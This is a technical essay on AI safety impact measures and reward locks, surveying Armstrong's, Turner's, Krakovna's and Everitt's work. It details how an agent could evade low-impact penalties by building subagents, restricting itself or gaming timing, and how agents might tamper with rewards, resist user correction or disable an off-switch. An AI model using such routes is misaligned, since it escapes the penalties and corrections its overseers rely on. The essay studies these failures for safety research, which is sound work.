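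If the penalty covers only losses, keeping V_parent from falling below the baseline is enough to keep V_pair from falling below it too, because V_pair is at least as large as V_parent. If the penalty covers gains, V_pair can be far above the baseline even when V_parent is exactly at it. In the world with the red and blue buttons, V_parent is 0.43 when the subagent stands next to the red button, but V_pair is 0.9.

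A subagent lets the agent and subagent together become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow, but not weaker. Armstrong remarks that the opposite would have better fit the spirit of low impact. He thinks subagents do more harm to attainable utility, which was meant to limit an agent's power, than to relative reachability, which was meant to keep many states within the agent's reach. That doesn't make relative reachability safer against a power-seeking agent, because it ignores gains even without a subagent.

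### The trade-off over control

If the subagent obeys every order, the parent in effect chooses both policies, so V_parent rises to V_pair. The parent therefore has to give up control to escape a penalty on gains.

A penalty on losses has the opposite effect. In one of Armstrong's variations, the parent starts 15 moves from the red button, so its attainable utility is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The parts for the subagent include no legs, so the parent must hand over its own if it wants the subagent to walk, and it can then never reach the red button by itself. If the subagent is independent and has no plans to press the red button, the parent's attainable utility drops to zero and it incurs a penalty of 0.21. The parent keeps its ability to get the button pressed if the subagent is obedient and isn't too far from the button, because it could order the subagent to press it. It instead orders the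 subagent straight past the red button to the blue one.

Since attainable utility penalizes both gains and losses, the parent needs exactly the right amount of control over the subagent. Armstrong's example again has only one set of legs, but the parent starts eight moves from the red button. The subagent must stay within eight squares of the button and, if ordered to go there, take exactly eight turns to arrive. A faster arrival would raise the parent's attainable utility above γ⁸, and a slower one would lower it below γ⁸.

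Armstrong gives an everyday parallel for this contrived-sounding situation. Suppose the auxiliary reward is the amount of cash he has on him. He could keep that amount low by spending whatever he gets, while carrying a bank card so that he can always withdraw more.

Armstrong also describes a more general arrangement. With the parent's help, the subagent cripples the parent until the parent can only do nothing or ask for more of a particular auxiliary reward. While the parent stays silent, the subagent keeps every auxiliary reward at or below its baseline level. If the parent asked, the subagent would raise the requested reward to its baseline level. The parent never asks, and the penalty is zero however powerful the subagent becomes. Armstrong expects that a sufficiently powerful subagent could do this, but the penalty still applies while it is getting into that position.

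### From "do not be able to" to "do not"

The table has "mostly" for attainable utility because a penalty on gains still imposes one restriction. The parent's best policy for R must do at least as well as the policy it really follows, so

v(π_actual, σ(π_actual)) ≤ V_parent

If the parent holds V_parent at the baseline, the amount of R that the parent and subagent actually produce can't rise above the baseline either. The designers wanted an agent that was unable to raise R, but they get a pair of agents that are able to raise it and don't.

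This restriction is usually much weaker than one based on Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion questions, which are meant to be so numerous and varied that any bid for power would change some of the answers. Auxiliary rewards don't have to meet that standard, because their purpose is to reveal changes in ability. In the corridor of teleporters, the robot's ability to reach the red button was a useful sign that it had learned to teleport, but designers learn almost nothing from whether anyone actually stands on the button. Armstrong notes that unless designers choose the auxiliary rewards as carefully as the questions, the subagent can probably become very powerful without noticeably raising any of them, after which it can control them all.

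### The cost of measuring the world instead

These results seem to favour twenty billion questions with an inaction baseline. But the designers would then have to decide which facts matter, and physical size is a poor guide. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the planets' orbits shift significantly within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison.

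Small causes with large effects are another difficulty. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want making the breakfast to count as a high impact, so they propose counting only changes that someone could have predicted. Lindner and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. An agent with an excellent model of physics can foresee far-reaching consequences of almost any movement, and a penalty on all of them would stop it from acting at all.

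An indexical measure avoids much of this trouble. The Alignment Newsletter counts it as an attraction of attainable utility, at least as a concept, that the agent needs to reason only about its own beliefs and not directly about the outside world, so such butterfly effects are no longer a problem. But the measure's indexicality is also what lets subagents get around the penalty.

Designers can't simply adopt the inaction baseline either, because it gives an agent a reason to undo its own work, as when it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. Lindner and colleagues add that undoing things is sometimes right. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, because the wind could knock over a vase inside. Under a stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't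 cancel it. They find that existing baselines either remove the incentive to undo things or allow the harmful kind of undoing along with the useful kind, and they call for a new baseline.

### Escaping without a subagent

In Armstrong's limiting case, the parent sits in a box inside the subagent. The subagent has promised to obey the parent's orders in certain circumstances, but those circumstances never arise and the parent never gives any orders. For practical purposes, the whole machine is the original agent with fewer restrictions. This suggests that an agent could get the same result without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions.

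Another of Armstrong's grid worlds shows how. A robot starts seven steps from a red button, which provides the only auxiliary reward. The blue button is eight steps away by a route that passes three steps north of the red button, or 46 by a detour. Armstrong works with symbols, but this example assumes that the blue button is worth 2, the red button is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.8 and the weight of the penalty is 1. Moving from n to m steps from the red button then incurs a penalty of |0.8ⁿ − 0.8ᵐ|. For simplicity, the penalties add up without discounting.

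On the short route, the robot's attainable utility rises from 0.21 to 0.51 and falls back, for a total penalty of 0.60. The blue button is worth 2 × 0.8⁸, or 0.34, at the start, so the trip is worth −0.27. The detour is worse because the reward shrinks almost to zero and the penalties come to 0.42. The robot therefore stays where it is, which is worth 0.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 31 turns. The red button is then more than 30 turns away, and the attainable utility falls from 0.21 to almost 0. The robot incurs a one-time penalty of 0.21. It can then walk past the red button with no further penalty, because moving closer no longer lets it reach the button sooner. The trip now has a value of 0.34 − 0.21 = 0.13, so the robot goes.

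The robot was never going to press the red button. It blocks that move only because the penalty depends on what the robot could do. People, by contrast, usually restrict their own choices to resist a temptation, as when a drinker hands over the car keys before a party.

Armstrong finds the same incentive under the starting-state and inaction baselines, so the stepwise baseline isn't the cause. He traces it to the definition of attainable utility, which takes a maximum over all the policies available to the agent. An agent that can remove policies from that set can change the maximum. If the penalty depended only on the states of the world, removing policies would achieve nothing. But Armstrong adds that the distinction between states and available policies isn't sharp, because "the robot can't go south" can itself be written as a fact about the state.

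Discussing Armstrong's work in the Alignment Newsletter, Flo argues that an agent could commit itself never to pursue the auxiliary rewards beyond a certain point and still look very powerful to everyone else. Flo therefore suggests measuring power from people's point of view instead of the agent's. In the same issue, Rohin Shah agrees that attainable utility is a proxy for power that becomes unreliable when an agent has a reason to exploit it. He sees subagents as just a particularly clear example of this.

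### Seven conditions

Armstrong's constructions rely on the following assumptions, though he doesn't list them in one place. Some versions need only a few of them.

1. The primary reward pays whoever achieves the result. The parent profits from standing still only because it gets the reward when the subagent presses the blue button. A robot that restricts itself and then walks to the button doesn't need this condition.

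2. The penalty names one agent. Under an inaction baseline, this is what keeps the subagent's abilities out of the calculation. Under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, the parent can do without it, since non-indexical penalties vanish as well.

3. The penalty is computed from what that agent could do. The parent can then lower its penalty by changing options that it never meant to use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows designers to replace attainable utilities with other scoring functions, so whether its penalties meet this condition depends on the function they choose.

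4. Inaction costs nothing. A stepwise baseline guarantees this. Under an inaction baseline, an idle parent avoids the penalty only while the subagent keeps the parent's attainable utilities where they would have been. One reader of Armstrong's posts considered removing the comparison with inaction from the formula, but saw that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at whatever the auxiliary reward measures.

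5. Building the subagent goes unmeasured. Twenty billion questions and relative reachability hardly register a small construction project, provided that the questions and states don't describe the agents themselves. With attainable utility, the parent has to plan the work so that its own abilities stay level.

6. The parent gives up control. This is necessary only for escaping a penalty on gains. If the penalty also covers losses, the parent may have to keep enough control to preserve the abilities it had before.

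7. The designer cannot list what counts as a subagent. With such a list, the designer could penalize V_pair directly. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a subagent in a way that separates it from, say, a boulder that the parent sets rolling. A penalty on the abilities of every other agent would avoid the need for a definition, but it would cover people too, and the parent could then lower its penalty by holding them back.

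## Penalizing the agent for gaining power over its own goal

In Armstrong's button world, the parent can let a subagent hold the parent's ability to reach the red button at exactly 0.43, because the parent never wanted to press that button. Alex Turner tried to remove this indifference in *Reframing Impact*, a 2020 series of posts. He replaced the auxiliary reward with the agent's own primary reward, so that the agent is penalized for becoming more able to earn that reward. A parent that wants the blue button pressed should be reluctant to limit its own ability to get it pressed.

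Turner meant this for extremely capable systems. He later told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that the biggest loss from such systems would come from "the AI seeking power and taking it from us" rather than from broken vases.

### The revised penalty

Turner first considered an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on as a proxy for power, since hoarding resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world all help an agent survive. But the agent could build a machine that, like Armstrong's subagent, keeps the agent's measured ability to survive constant while the agent becomes much better at achieving its primary goal.

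Using the primary reward R₀ in place of the auxiliary reward led Turner to change the rest of the formula too. Let V₀ and Q₀ be the attainable utilities V_R and Q_R with R₀ in place of R. The gain from an action is

GAIN(s, a) = E[V₀(s′)] − E[V₀(s″)]

where s′ is the next state if the agent takes action a, s″ is the next state if it does nothing, and E stands for the expected value. The agent then receives

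R₀(s, a) − λ × max(GAIN(s, a), 0) / (V₀(s) − Q₀(s, ∅))

The gain excludes the reward the agent earns on the current step. Otherwise the penalty would apply to all the reward the agent collected, when Turner wanted to penalize only increases in its power. Evan Hubinger pointed out to him that this exclusion is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab as much reward as it can one step at a time.

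Taking the maximum with 0 removes the penalty on losses. An agent that wants R₀ already has a reason not to lose its ability to earn it. Turner also didn't want to discourage cautious plans, which tend to give up some of the R₀ that the agent could have had.

The new denominator is what the agent loses by wasting one step. Keeping the old scale would have meant dividing by Q₀(s, ∅), which grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty would have shrunk when it mattered most. Turner also suspected that small gains near the maximum reward are the dangerous ones. An agent might get from 50% to 90% of the maximum by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 90% to 99% probably involves taking power away from people.

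To see the effect of the new scale, suppose a robot is three moves from its goal, the third move gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, V₀ is 0.9² = 0.81. At the next step V₀ will be 0.9 if the robot moves and 0.81 if it waits, so moving gains 0.09. Wasting a step loses 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081. The penalty for the first move is therefore 0.09/0.081, or about 1.11, times the weight λ. The second move incurs the same penalty, and the third incurs none because its reward is immediate. Any move that is best for R₀ incurs a penalty of about λ, however small the gain, unless its reward is immediate. When doing nothing is already the best option, the denominator is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

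### Why a subagent should no longer help

Turner's argument begins with his catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that badly specified goals tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal because they give agents a reason to seek power. If this is true, an agent with no reason to gain power has no reason to cause a catastrophe. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

The next premise is that an agent gains power to do better at its own goal. A penalty on becoming better at that goal should therefore remove the reason to gain power. The designers can calculate this penalty because they wrote the goal.

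But the agent maximizes R₀ minus the penalty, and not R₀ itself. Perhaps it could become much better at earning this penalized reward while V₀ stayed low. Turner rules this out with an inequality. Write V_P(s) for the most penalized reward the agent could expect from state s. Then in every state

V₀(s) ≥ V_P(s)

Under any policy, the total penalized reward is the total primary reward minus penalties that are never negative. The best total with penalties, V_P, therefore can't exceed the best total without them, V₀, so keeping V₀ low also keeps V_P low.

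Turner applied this to a subagent that makes all the parent's later actions equally good for R₀, which would neutralize the penalty. He argued that such a subagent would destroy the parent's ability to do better at its primary goal, so he saw no reason for the parent to build it.

A reply below his post pointed out that only the *parent's* actions have to be equally good. The subagent can cripple the parent so that its actions make no difference, and then maximize R₀ itself. The parent still receives the reward, since R₀ doesn't depend on who achieves the result. The inequality still holds, but it offers no protection, because V₀ is high when the subagent is about to earn a lot of R₀, and so the penalized reward can be high too. The weak point is the assumption that an agent gaining power over its goal will incur a penalty. The formula measures only the difference between acting and waiting,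 and a crippled parent does equally well either way.

### Finishing on time or a turn late

The parent still has to build the subagent, and each turn spent building it should bring the reward closer and so incur a penalty. In an appendix to his proposal, Turner quoted a way around this penalty from private correspondence with Armstrong, and credited a commenter called Ofer with noticing the problem first.

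Suppose construction takes ten turns and the finished subagent needs three more to secure the reward. The parent first writes the subagent's program, which tells it to restrain the parent for one turn before maximizing R₀ if it is finished on time, and to start maximizing R₀ at once if it is finished a turn late. In both cases the reward arrives 14 turns after the start and is worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. At every turn, the parent's prospects are the same whether it keeps building or pauses once, so the gain is zero. The parent never pauses. Once the subagent exists, the parent stands still and, as before, incurs no further penalty.

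The parent loses little by wasting the turn. Without the wasted turn, the reward would be worth about 0.25, but the parent would incur a penalty of 1.11λ on each of the ten building turns. With λ = 0.1, these penalties total about 0.72 after discounting, nearly three times the value of the reward.

This works against the penalty with the old scale, but the new denominator adds a complication that Armstrong's quoted argument doesn't address. If building the subagent is the best plan for R₀, an exact tie between building and pausing also makes the denominator zero, and under Turner's rule the agent then does nothing. If building is very slightly better than pausing, the gain and the denominator shrink together, and the penalty is about λ again. Armstrong assumes only that building is close to optimal, so some third option might keep the denominator above zero, but he doesn't say what it would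 be.

The second half of the argument doesn't need the same correction, because standing still incurs no penalty under the new scale either. If the parent is penalized for building a subagent, the penalties stop once the subagent is finished. For a job that takes a hundred moves and gives a reward only at the end, the parent incurs about a hundred penalties by working alone, but only about ten by building a subagent in ten turns and then waiting.

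Turner thought the baseline could just as well be a random action as inaction, provided it didn't systematically help the agent. One commenter asked whether a random baseline would stop subagents, since the parent would have to give its subagent random orders to avoid the penalty. The same commenter then suggested that a parent with many possible actions could get around this by arranging for most of them to mean "maximize the primary reward".

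By 2021 Krakovna had other reasons to give up the stepwise baseline, mainly that it discourages an agent from cleaning up after itself. But she told AXRP (2021) that she had no satisfying replacement. A comparison with a world where the agent never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent runs, and restarting the comparison after each subtask seemed ad hoc to her.

Turner conceded that his formula did not settle the problem. He basically agreed with Armstrong that self-restriction, with or without a subagent, undermines the penalty. This loophole had survived all his other changes, which he took as some evidence, though not very strong, of a harder problem. He wrote that people had often announced that some flaw doomed his method, and the flaw had usually turned out to be a fixable design choice. Armstrong replied that people had also often announced that an impact measure would work,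 and he had then found a way to break it. Neither track record is much evidence about this particular flaw.

### The off-switch test

Turner reported one test of the revised formula. It used Correction, a gridworld version of his off-switch example with about 19 states. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but it can't get there before the shutdown unless it disables the switch. The designers want it to accept the shutdown.

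The earlier agent, which used an auxiliary reward and a single-step comparison, disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was at most 1. The revised agent did so only when λ was at most 0.125. Turner had expected an improvement, because the new scale keeps the penalty from vanishing when the formula uses a single-step comparison.

The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because the earlier agent incurs its main penalty, of about λ, when it reaches the goal and the level ends. The revised agent incurs penalties before it reaches the goal, for following the best route. In this level, an agent penalized too heavily to do anything also behaves just as well as one that respects its off-switch. The agent had no way to build a subagent, so the test has no bearing on Armstrong's objection.

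### The dispute over the repair

Krakovna rejected the revised formula in the comments on *Reframing Impact*. She expected that rewarding an agent while penalizing its ability to earn that same reward would make it either do nothing or simply maximize the reward, depending on the penalty's weight. She credited Rohin Shah with this objection.

The robot three moves from its goal shows how this can happen. Suppose a vase stands on the direct route, and a detour around it takes five moves. The direct route is worth 0.81 − 2.11λ. The detour is worth 0.66 − 2.71λ, since its first move leads away from the goal and incurs no penalty, but the next three moves do. The direct route is therefore better at every weight λ. If the weight is below about 0.38, the robot drives through the vase. Above that, it stays where it is.

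This is a serious problem for the way Turner hoped to set the weight. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, he wanted designers to start with a high value and lower it gradually. He argued that this would avoid catastrophe if catastrophic plans incurred, say, ten times the penalty of the most impactful reasonable plan. As Krakovna told AXRP, the procedure depends on a broad range of useful weights. For the robot, there is no useful range. Even with a well-behaved weight, Turner expected competing companies to keep allowing their systems a little more impact until one went too far.

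A reader raised a related problem. An AI that makes paperclips may first have to move its arm towards some wire, which earns no reward yet but puts it in a better position to earn reward later. Turner agreed that the formula might penalize this heavily, and called it weird that an agent would be penalized for moving towards its objective.

Krakovna's other main objection was that the revised penalty can't prevent side effects even in principle. Breaking a vase can change an agent's ability to earn random auxiliary rewards, but it may not affect the agent's ability to earn its own reward. She imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. It would incur no penalty for carelessly letting one escape and causing a pandemic, since that wouldn't help it design more viruses, but it would incur one for reading biology textbooks, which would.

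Turner accepted that the formula was quite unsuitable for side effects like those in SafeLife. He had designed it for a superintelligent agent, which would avoid breaking vases as long as people had the power to punish it. He thought the first task was to stop it from taking that power away. Krakovna doubted that this covered the worst outcomes, since pandemics and accidental nuclear war could happen without anyone seizing power.

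Shah asked what it would mean to pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month but may not increase production capacity or upgrade the machines. Shah asked whether this manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to a steel with fewer defects. Shah thought the instruction made sense only because Turner had named the forbidden improvements. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them, though he still felt there was a real distinction to capture.

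Another commenter objected to the denominator. If one available action is extremely good for R₀, wasting a step loses a lot of reward, which makes every other gain in power at that moment look small. An agent might therefore give up its chance of colonizing distant galaxies to take over the Milky Way with little penalty. Turner replied that designers could keep the reward between 0 and 1, and that the outcome would depend on how large a gap they could create between reasonable plans and catastrophic ones.

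Krakovna also complained that Turner had tried the formula only in the off-switch world. Turner disputed her claim that nobody had validated it, but accepted that nobody had done so thoroughly. Krakovna proposed a test in which an agent could simply put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The formula would pass if some weight produced the first behaviour, rather than the agent only switching between the other two as the weight changed.

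At the end of his series, Turner thought it 65% likely that, for superhuman agents, penalizing gains in an agent's ability to pursue its own goal was better than penalizing gains in its ability to pursue other goals. He later told a reader that he had come to think it was worse. On AXRP, he was leaning against there being any clean way to stop power-seeking by maximizing a utility function, but still thought some measure of an agent's ability to pursue its main goal might work. He has since rejected the idea that a reward function specifies an agent's goal.

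Later work has not settled the dispute over subagents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists three limitations of the original penalty, none of them about subagents. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends that penalty to agents that act on uncertain beliefs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the agents that an agent builds, but it tries to make them accept correction instead of measuring their impact.

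## What a reward lock protects, and when an agent wants to get around it

Whether subagents threaten a reward lock depends on what the agent would gain by changing its reward, and whether it would gain the same thing by building another agent that lacks the locked term.

### A reward function that the agent can change

Everitt and colleagues treat the program that computes the agent's reward as one more variable that the agent can influence. At step t the agent receives

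R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the setting of the reward function at that step. The setting at the next step depends on the present setting, the state, the agent's action and the setting that the designers intended. This allows for corrections by a user as well as interference by the agent.

In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward at each step is

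d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The parameters d and r are each either +1 or −1, and the agent flips one by standing on its tile on the grid. The designers want d = +1 and r = −1, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. A user stands next to the starting point and corrects both parameters if the agent passes over the user's tile. The agent counts as tampering if it walks around the user or steps on a parameter tile. The grid holds two rocks and one diamond. For the sums below, suppose the goal area has room for all three.

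A standard agent maximizes observed reward, the sum of whatever reward values it receives. It sets both parameters to +1, pushes everything into the goal area and receives 3 per step. The intended reward function assigns this result −1. Such an agent has a reason to tamper unless its reward function already gives every state the maximum.

A reward-preserving agent judges the future by the reward function it has now. At step k it maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over all later steps t. Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. If this agent flipped the diamond parameter, its later self would push in the diamond, which loses a point under the current function. If it met the user, its later self would stop collecting rocks. So it avoids the tiles and the user and pushes in the two rocks, which earns 2 per step under its own reward function and −2 under the intended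 one.

A change-ignoring agent also judges the future by its current reward function, but it plans as if it will keep using that function to choose all its later actions. A change of reward does not affect this plan, so the agent neither seeks nor avoids one. It takes the direct route past the user, who corrects it, and then collects the diamond for a reward of 1 per step, as the designers intended.

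The reward-preserving agent and the change-ignoring agent are both current-reward agents, and both can undo their own earlier work when their reward changes. For example, an agent might push rocks into the goal area, then clear them out to make room for diamonds. The reward-preserving agent foresees this and tries to prevent the change, while the change-ignoring agent doesn't take it into account. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

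These results come from causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that variable to its reward. Even when such a chain exists, the agent may have no reason to influence the variable. For the reward-preserving agent, one chain through the reward function remains. Its action affects its later reward function, which affects its later self's actions, which affect the world.

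The results also require three assumptions:

1. The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it, because an agent might then change its reward to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate.

2. The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise a reward-preserving agent might alter it because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. Change-ignoring agents can do without this assumption if they also assume that their later selves won't observe the new function.

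3. The reward for a state depends only on that state, and not on which reward function the agent has at the time. Everitt and colleagues give no example of this going wrong, but one is easy to construct. A bonus for every step on which the diamond parameter stands at +1 would give the agent a reason to flip that parameter for its own sake.

### The earlier theorem about self-modification

In 2016, Everitt, Filan and colleagues compared three ways their chess agent could value the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best policy is to make that function return 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, the maximum for any agent. An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function but expects to keep following its current policy however it rewrites itself. It therefore sees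 every rewrite as harmless and may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent scores the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how a rewrite would change its behaviour. It won't submit the command that sets its utility to 1, because a later self that is satisfied with any move would win fewer games. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to is also optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations that arise. This holds even if the utility function doesn't punish self-modification, which they count as an advantage because a blanket punishment would also prevent useful changes such as faster code.

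"Realistic agent" is an earlier name for the reward-preserving agent, and the ignorant agent closely resembles the change-ignoring one. Indifference to rewrites was a danger in the 2016 paper, because the agent might ruin itself, but an advantage in the later paper, because the agent lets people correct it.

The theorem assumes perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result does not hold for agents with bounded rationality. A real system might therefore spoil a reward it would have preferred to keep, and a lock could prevent that.

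Another weakness of the realistic agent is that it resists correction if the designers got its goal wrong. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) extends this point to almost any goal that a capable agent regards as settled. People who can override the agent might stop it from achieving its goal, so it has an incentive to make an override less likely. Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare wouldn't remove this incentive, though it would rule out destroying people. An agent that is uncertain about its own goal can prefer to defer to people instead. In Everitt and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that tries to learn the intended reward function from the user visits the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy.

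A reward lock's purpose therefore depends on the agent. A reward-preserving agent wouldn't deliberately edit the locked term anyway, so the lock only guards against mistakes. A standard agent would edit the term at the first opportunity. If only part of its reward were locked, it would set the rest to the maximum, as in the chess example. After that, its reward could change only through the locked term, or if someone switched the agent off or restored the old function.

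### From later selves to other agents

Both models cover only the changes an agent makes to itself. Neither includes a second agent, so the conclusions below about agents that another agent builds are inferences from the models, not results Everitt and his colleagues proved.

An older discussion suggests how to make the step. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* compared three agents whose utility functions may change over time. A reader proposed a fourth, which judges the future by its current utility function even though it knows its later self will choose by a different one. This is essentially the reward-preserving agent. The reader said it could be seen as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game against one another.

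In a two-step example from the same discussion, an agent sends A or B, and then sends A or B again. Its current utility function assigns 10 to AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB. The agent can predict that, between the two choices, a program will rewrite the function so that AB is worth 10 and AA is worth −1. If the agent sends A first, its later self will send B, which is worth −1 by the current function. If it sends B first, its later self will send B again, which is worth 1. So the agent sends B, although it would have sent A if it could have trusted its later self to send A again.

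The calculation is the same if a different machine makes the second choice. The first agent only needs to know what that machine will do and how much the result is worth under the first agent's own reward. If the first agent builds the machine, it judges the machine by its effects, as it would any other part of the world.

In the causal diagrams, the builder's action affects the built agent's program, the program affects what the built agent does, and those actions affect the world and so the builder's reward. This chain doesn't pass through the builder's own reward function, so it stays intact if that function is locked or if the builder is designed to ignore changes to the function. The change-ignoring agent in the grid has no motive to tamper or to resist the user, but it can still have a motive to build another agent.

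A reward-preserving agent could also guard against correction by building a second robot. Suppose the agent can't avoid meeting the user. It could first build a robot that collects rocks and send it around the user's tile. After the user corrects the agent, the robot keeps collecting rocks, as the agent intended when it built it. The agent does this without editing its own reward or resisting the correction.

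A parent has a motive to leave the locked term out of an agent it builds if the parent expects the version without the term to produce more of the *parent's* reward, including the parent's own locked term, than the version with it. Whether the parent has this motive depends on what the locked term measures.

### A locked reward for the state of the world

Suppose the lock covers the parent's whole reward, and this reward is world-directed, meaning that it depends on the state of the world, no matter who brought that state about. An agent that pursues this reward will produce at least as much of it as an equally capable agent with a different goal. So when the parent builds an agent, it has good reason to pass on its own goal and usually no reason to choose another.

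A parent may sometimes build an agent that lacks the locked reward, even though the parent itself wants that reward as much as ever. For example, a parent that wants a clean city may build a machine that can only sweep streets, because a simple machine is easier to build than one that understands the whole goal. The sweeper still serves the locked reward. The privacy assumption can fail here too. If outsiders can inspect an agent's goals, a parent might get better terms by sending a negotiator that visibly wants something else. A parent can also mistakenly build an agent that pursues the wrong thing.

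That doesn't make the arrangement safe. If the designers locked in a reward for rocks when they wanted diamonds, the lock protects the wrong goal, and the parent has a reason to fill the world with helpers that collect rocks.

This argument also applies when the lock covers only part of the reward. If a locked term counts every broken vase, no matter who breaks it, the parent has to weigh the vases its helpers break against its other goals, just as it weighs the ones it breaks itself.

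### A charge on the agent's own conduct

A conduct term penalizes the agent only for what it does itself. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each parcel delivered, whoever delivers it, and a locked term takes away 2 points for each thing broken. The robot delivers 5 parcels a day and breaks nothing if it works carefully, or delivers 10 and breaks 5 things if it works carelessly. It can also spend a fifth of the day building a second robot, which then makes all the deliveries for the rest of the day at the same rates.

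| What the parent does | Parcels | Breakages | Parent's total if all breakages count | Parent's total if only its own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Works carelessly | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds a careful robot | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Builds a careless robot | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

If the locked term counts all breakages, the parent does best by working carefully itself. If the term counts only the parent's own breakages, the parent does best by building a careless robot, as long as building it takes less than half the day. A second robot with the same conduct term would work carefully and bring the parent only 4 points, so the parent has a motive to leave the term out.

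By building a careless robot, the parent gains the progress on its other goals that the conduct term would have prevented, minus the resources used to build the robot. If careful work were as fast as careless work, the parent would gain nothing from a careless robot. The parent therefore has the strongest motive to build one when the conduct term restrains it most.

The same example shows why a theorem about self-modification doesn't settle whether an agent will get around its reward. Without a lock, a reward-preserving robot could delete its conduct term but wouldn't. Its later self would deliver 10 parcels and break 5 things, and the current reward would still count those breakages as the robot's own, for a total of 0. Building a careless robot is worth 8. A lock would therefore prevent an edit the robot already doesn't want to make, but wouldn't stop it from building the careless robot.

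A standard agent has the opposite preferences. It would delete the conduct term if it could, so the lock matters a great deal. But if it can edit its delivery reward, it can make that reward return the maximum at every step and stop delivering parcels. It then has little use for a careless courier. It might still want a guard, because Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that in the worst case an agent that has given itself maximum utility cares only about surviving to enjoy it. If defending itself would mean breaking things, a separate guard could break them without the parent losing any points.

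### A signal at the agent's own input

A locked reward may also consist of a signal that the agent receives. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, contrast two agents that choose an action a by maximizing different sums:

Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

The upper sum runs over the states s that might result and the rewards r that the agent might observe in them. The lower sum contains no observed reward, only the utility u of each state. A chess agent that maximizes the lower sum tries to reach a winning position, while one that maximizes the upper sum would rather make its sensors register a win. Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers its users pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. Only the agent that maximizes the upper sum would enter the machine.

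Suppose a lock prevents the signal-maximizing agent from changing how its input becomes reward. The agent could build a copy without the lock that gives itself the maximum reward at every step, but that reward would arrive at the copy's input and add nothing to the agent's total. The agent therefore has no reason to build the copy for that reward alone, though it may still want a helper that can change what reaches its *own* input.

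In practice, it can be hard to tell a signal from a world-directed reward. One reader of Heinisch's post pointed out that a machine has only its sensory data, so its designers must find a way to teach it the difference between real and apparent utility. An agent meant to care about deliveries might care about delivery reports instead.

### Copies that count as the parent

So far the parent and the agent it builds have been clearly separate, but a parent might regard an exact copy as itself. How this affects its motives depends on the locked term. If the delivery robot counts a copy's breakages as its own, a careless copy is worth 8 − 8 = 0, so the robot goes back to working carefully. It could still build a robot of a different design that it doesn't regard as itself.

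The effect is reversed for an agent that maximizes a signal. If it counts a copy's reward as its own, it has a strong motive to build an unlocked copy that receives the maximum reward at every step, even if the copy does nothing else.

Designers could try to specify whether a conduct term covers an agent's copies when they write the term. A term based on the motor log of one machine doesn't cover any copies, regardless of how the parent thinks of them. A term that covers any machine running the same code includes exact copies, but perhaps not a copy with one line changed.

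### A lock that slows its owner down

A lock may also take up an agent's time or computing power. It might check every proposed rewrite, or keep the agent from replacing outdated code that the locked term depends on. A parent with a wholly world-directed reward could then have a motive to build an agent with the same goal but no lock.

Suppose the lock's checks use a fifth of the parent's computing time, and the parent produces 100 units of whatever it values each year. The same agent without the checks would produce 125. But the unlocked agent might corrupt its own goal. If this happens at the start with probability p and makes the agent's work worthless, its expected output is 125 × (1 − p). The parent prefers to build the unlocked agent whenever p is below 0.2.

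Here the parent wants to drop the protection because it trusts the new agent to keep the goal without it, not because it wants to escape the goal. Tětek and colleagues' result gives a reason to doubt that trust, and a parent with bounded rationality may also estimate p badly.

### Reward as a goal and reward as training

All of this assumes that an agent calculates its reward and tries to maximize it. Turner now thinks this misdescribes trained systems. In his view, reward during training works more like a setting for how much each example changes the system. It shapes what the system does but doesn't necessarily become the system's goal.

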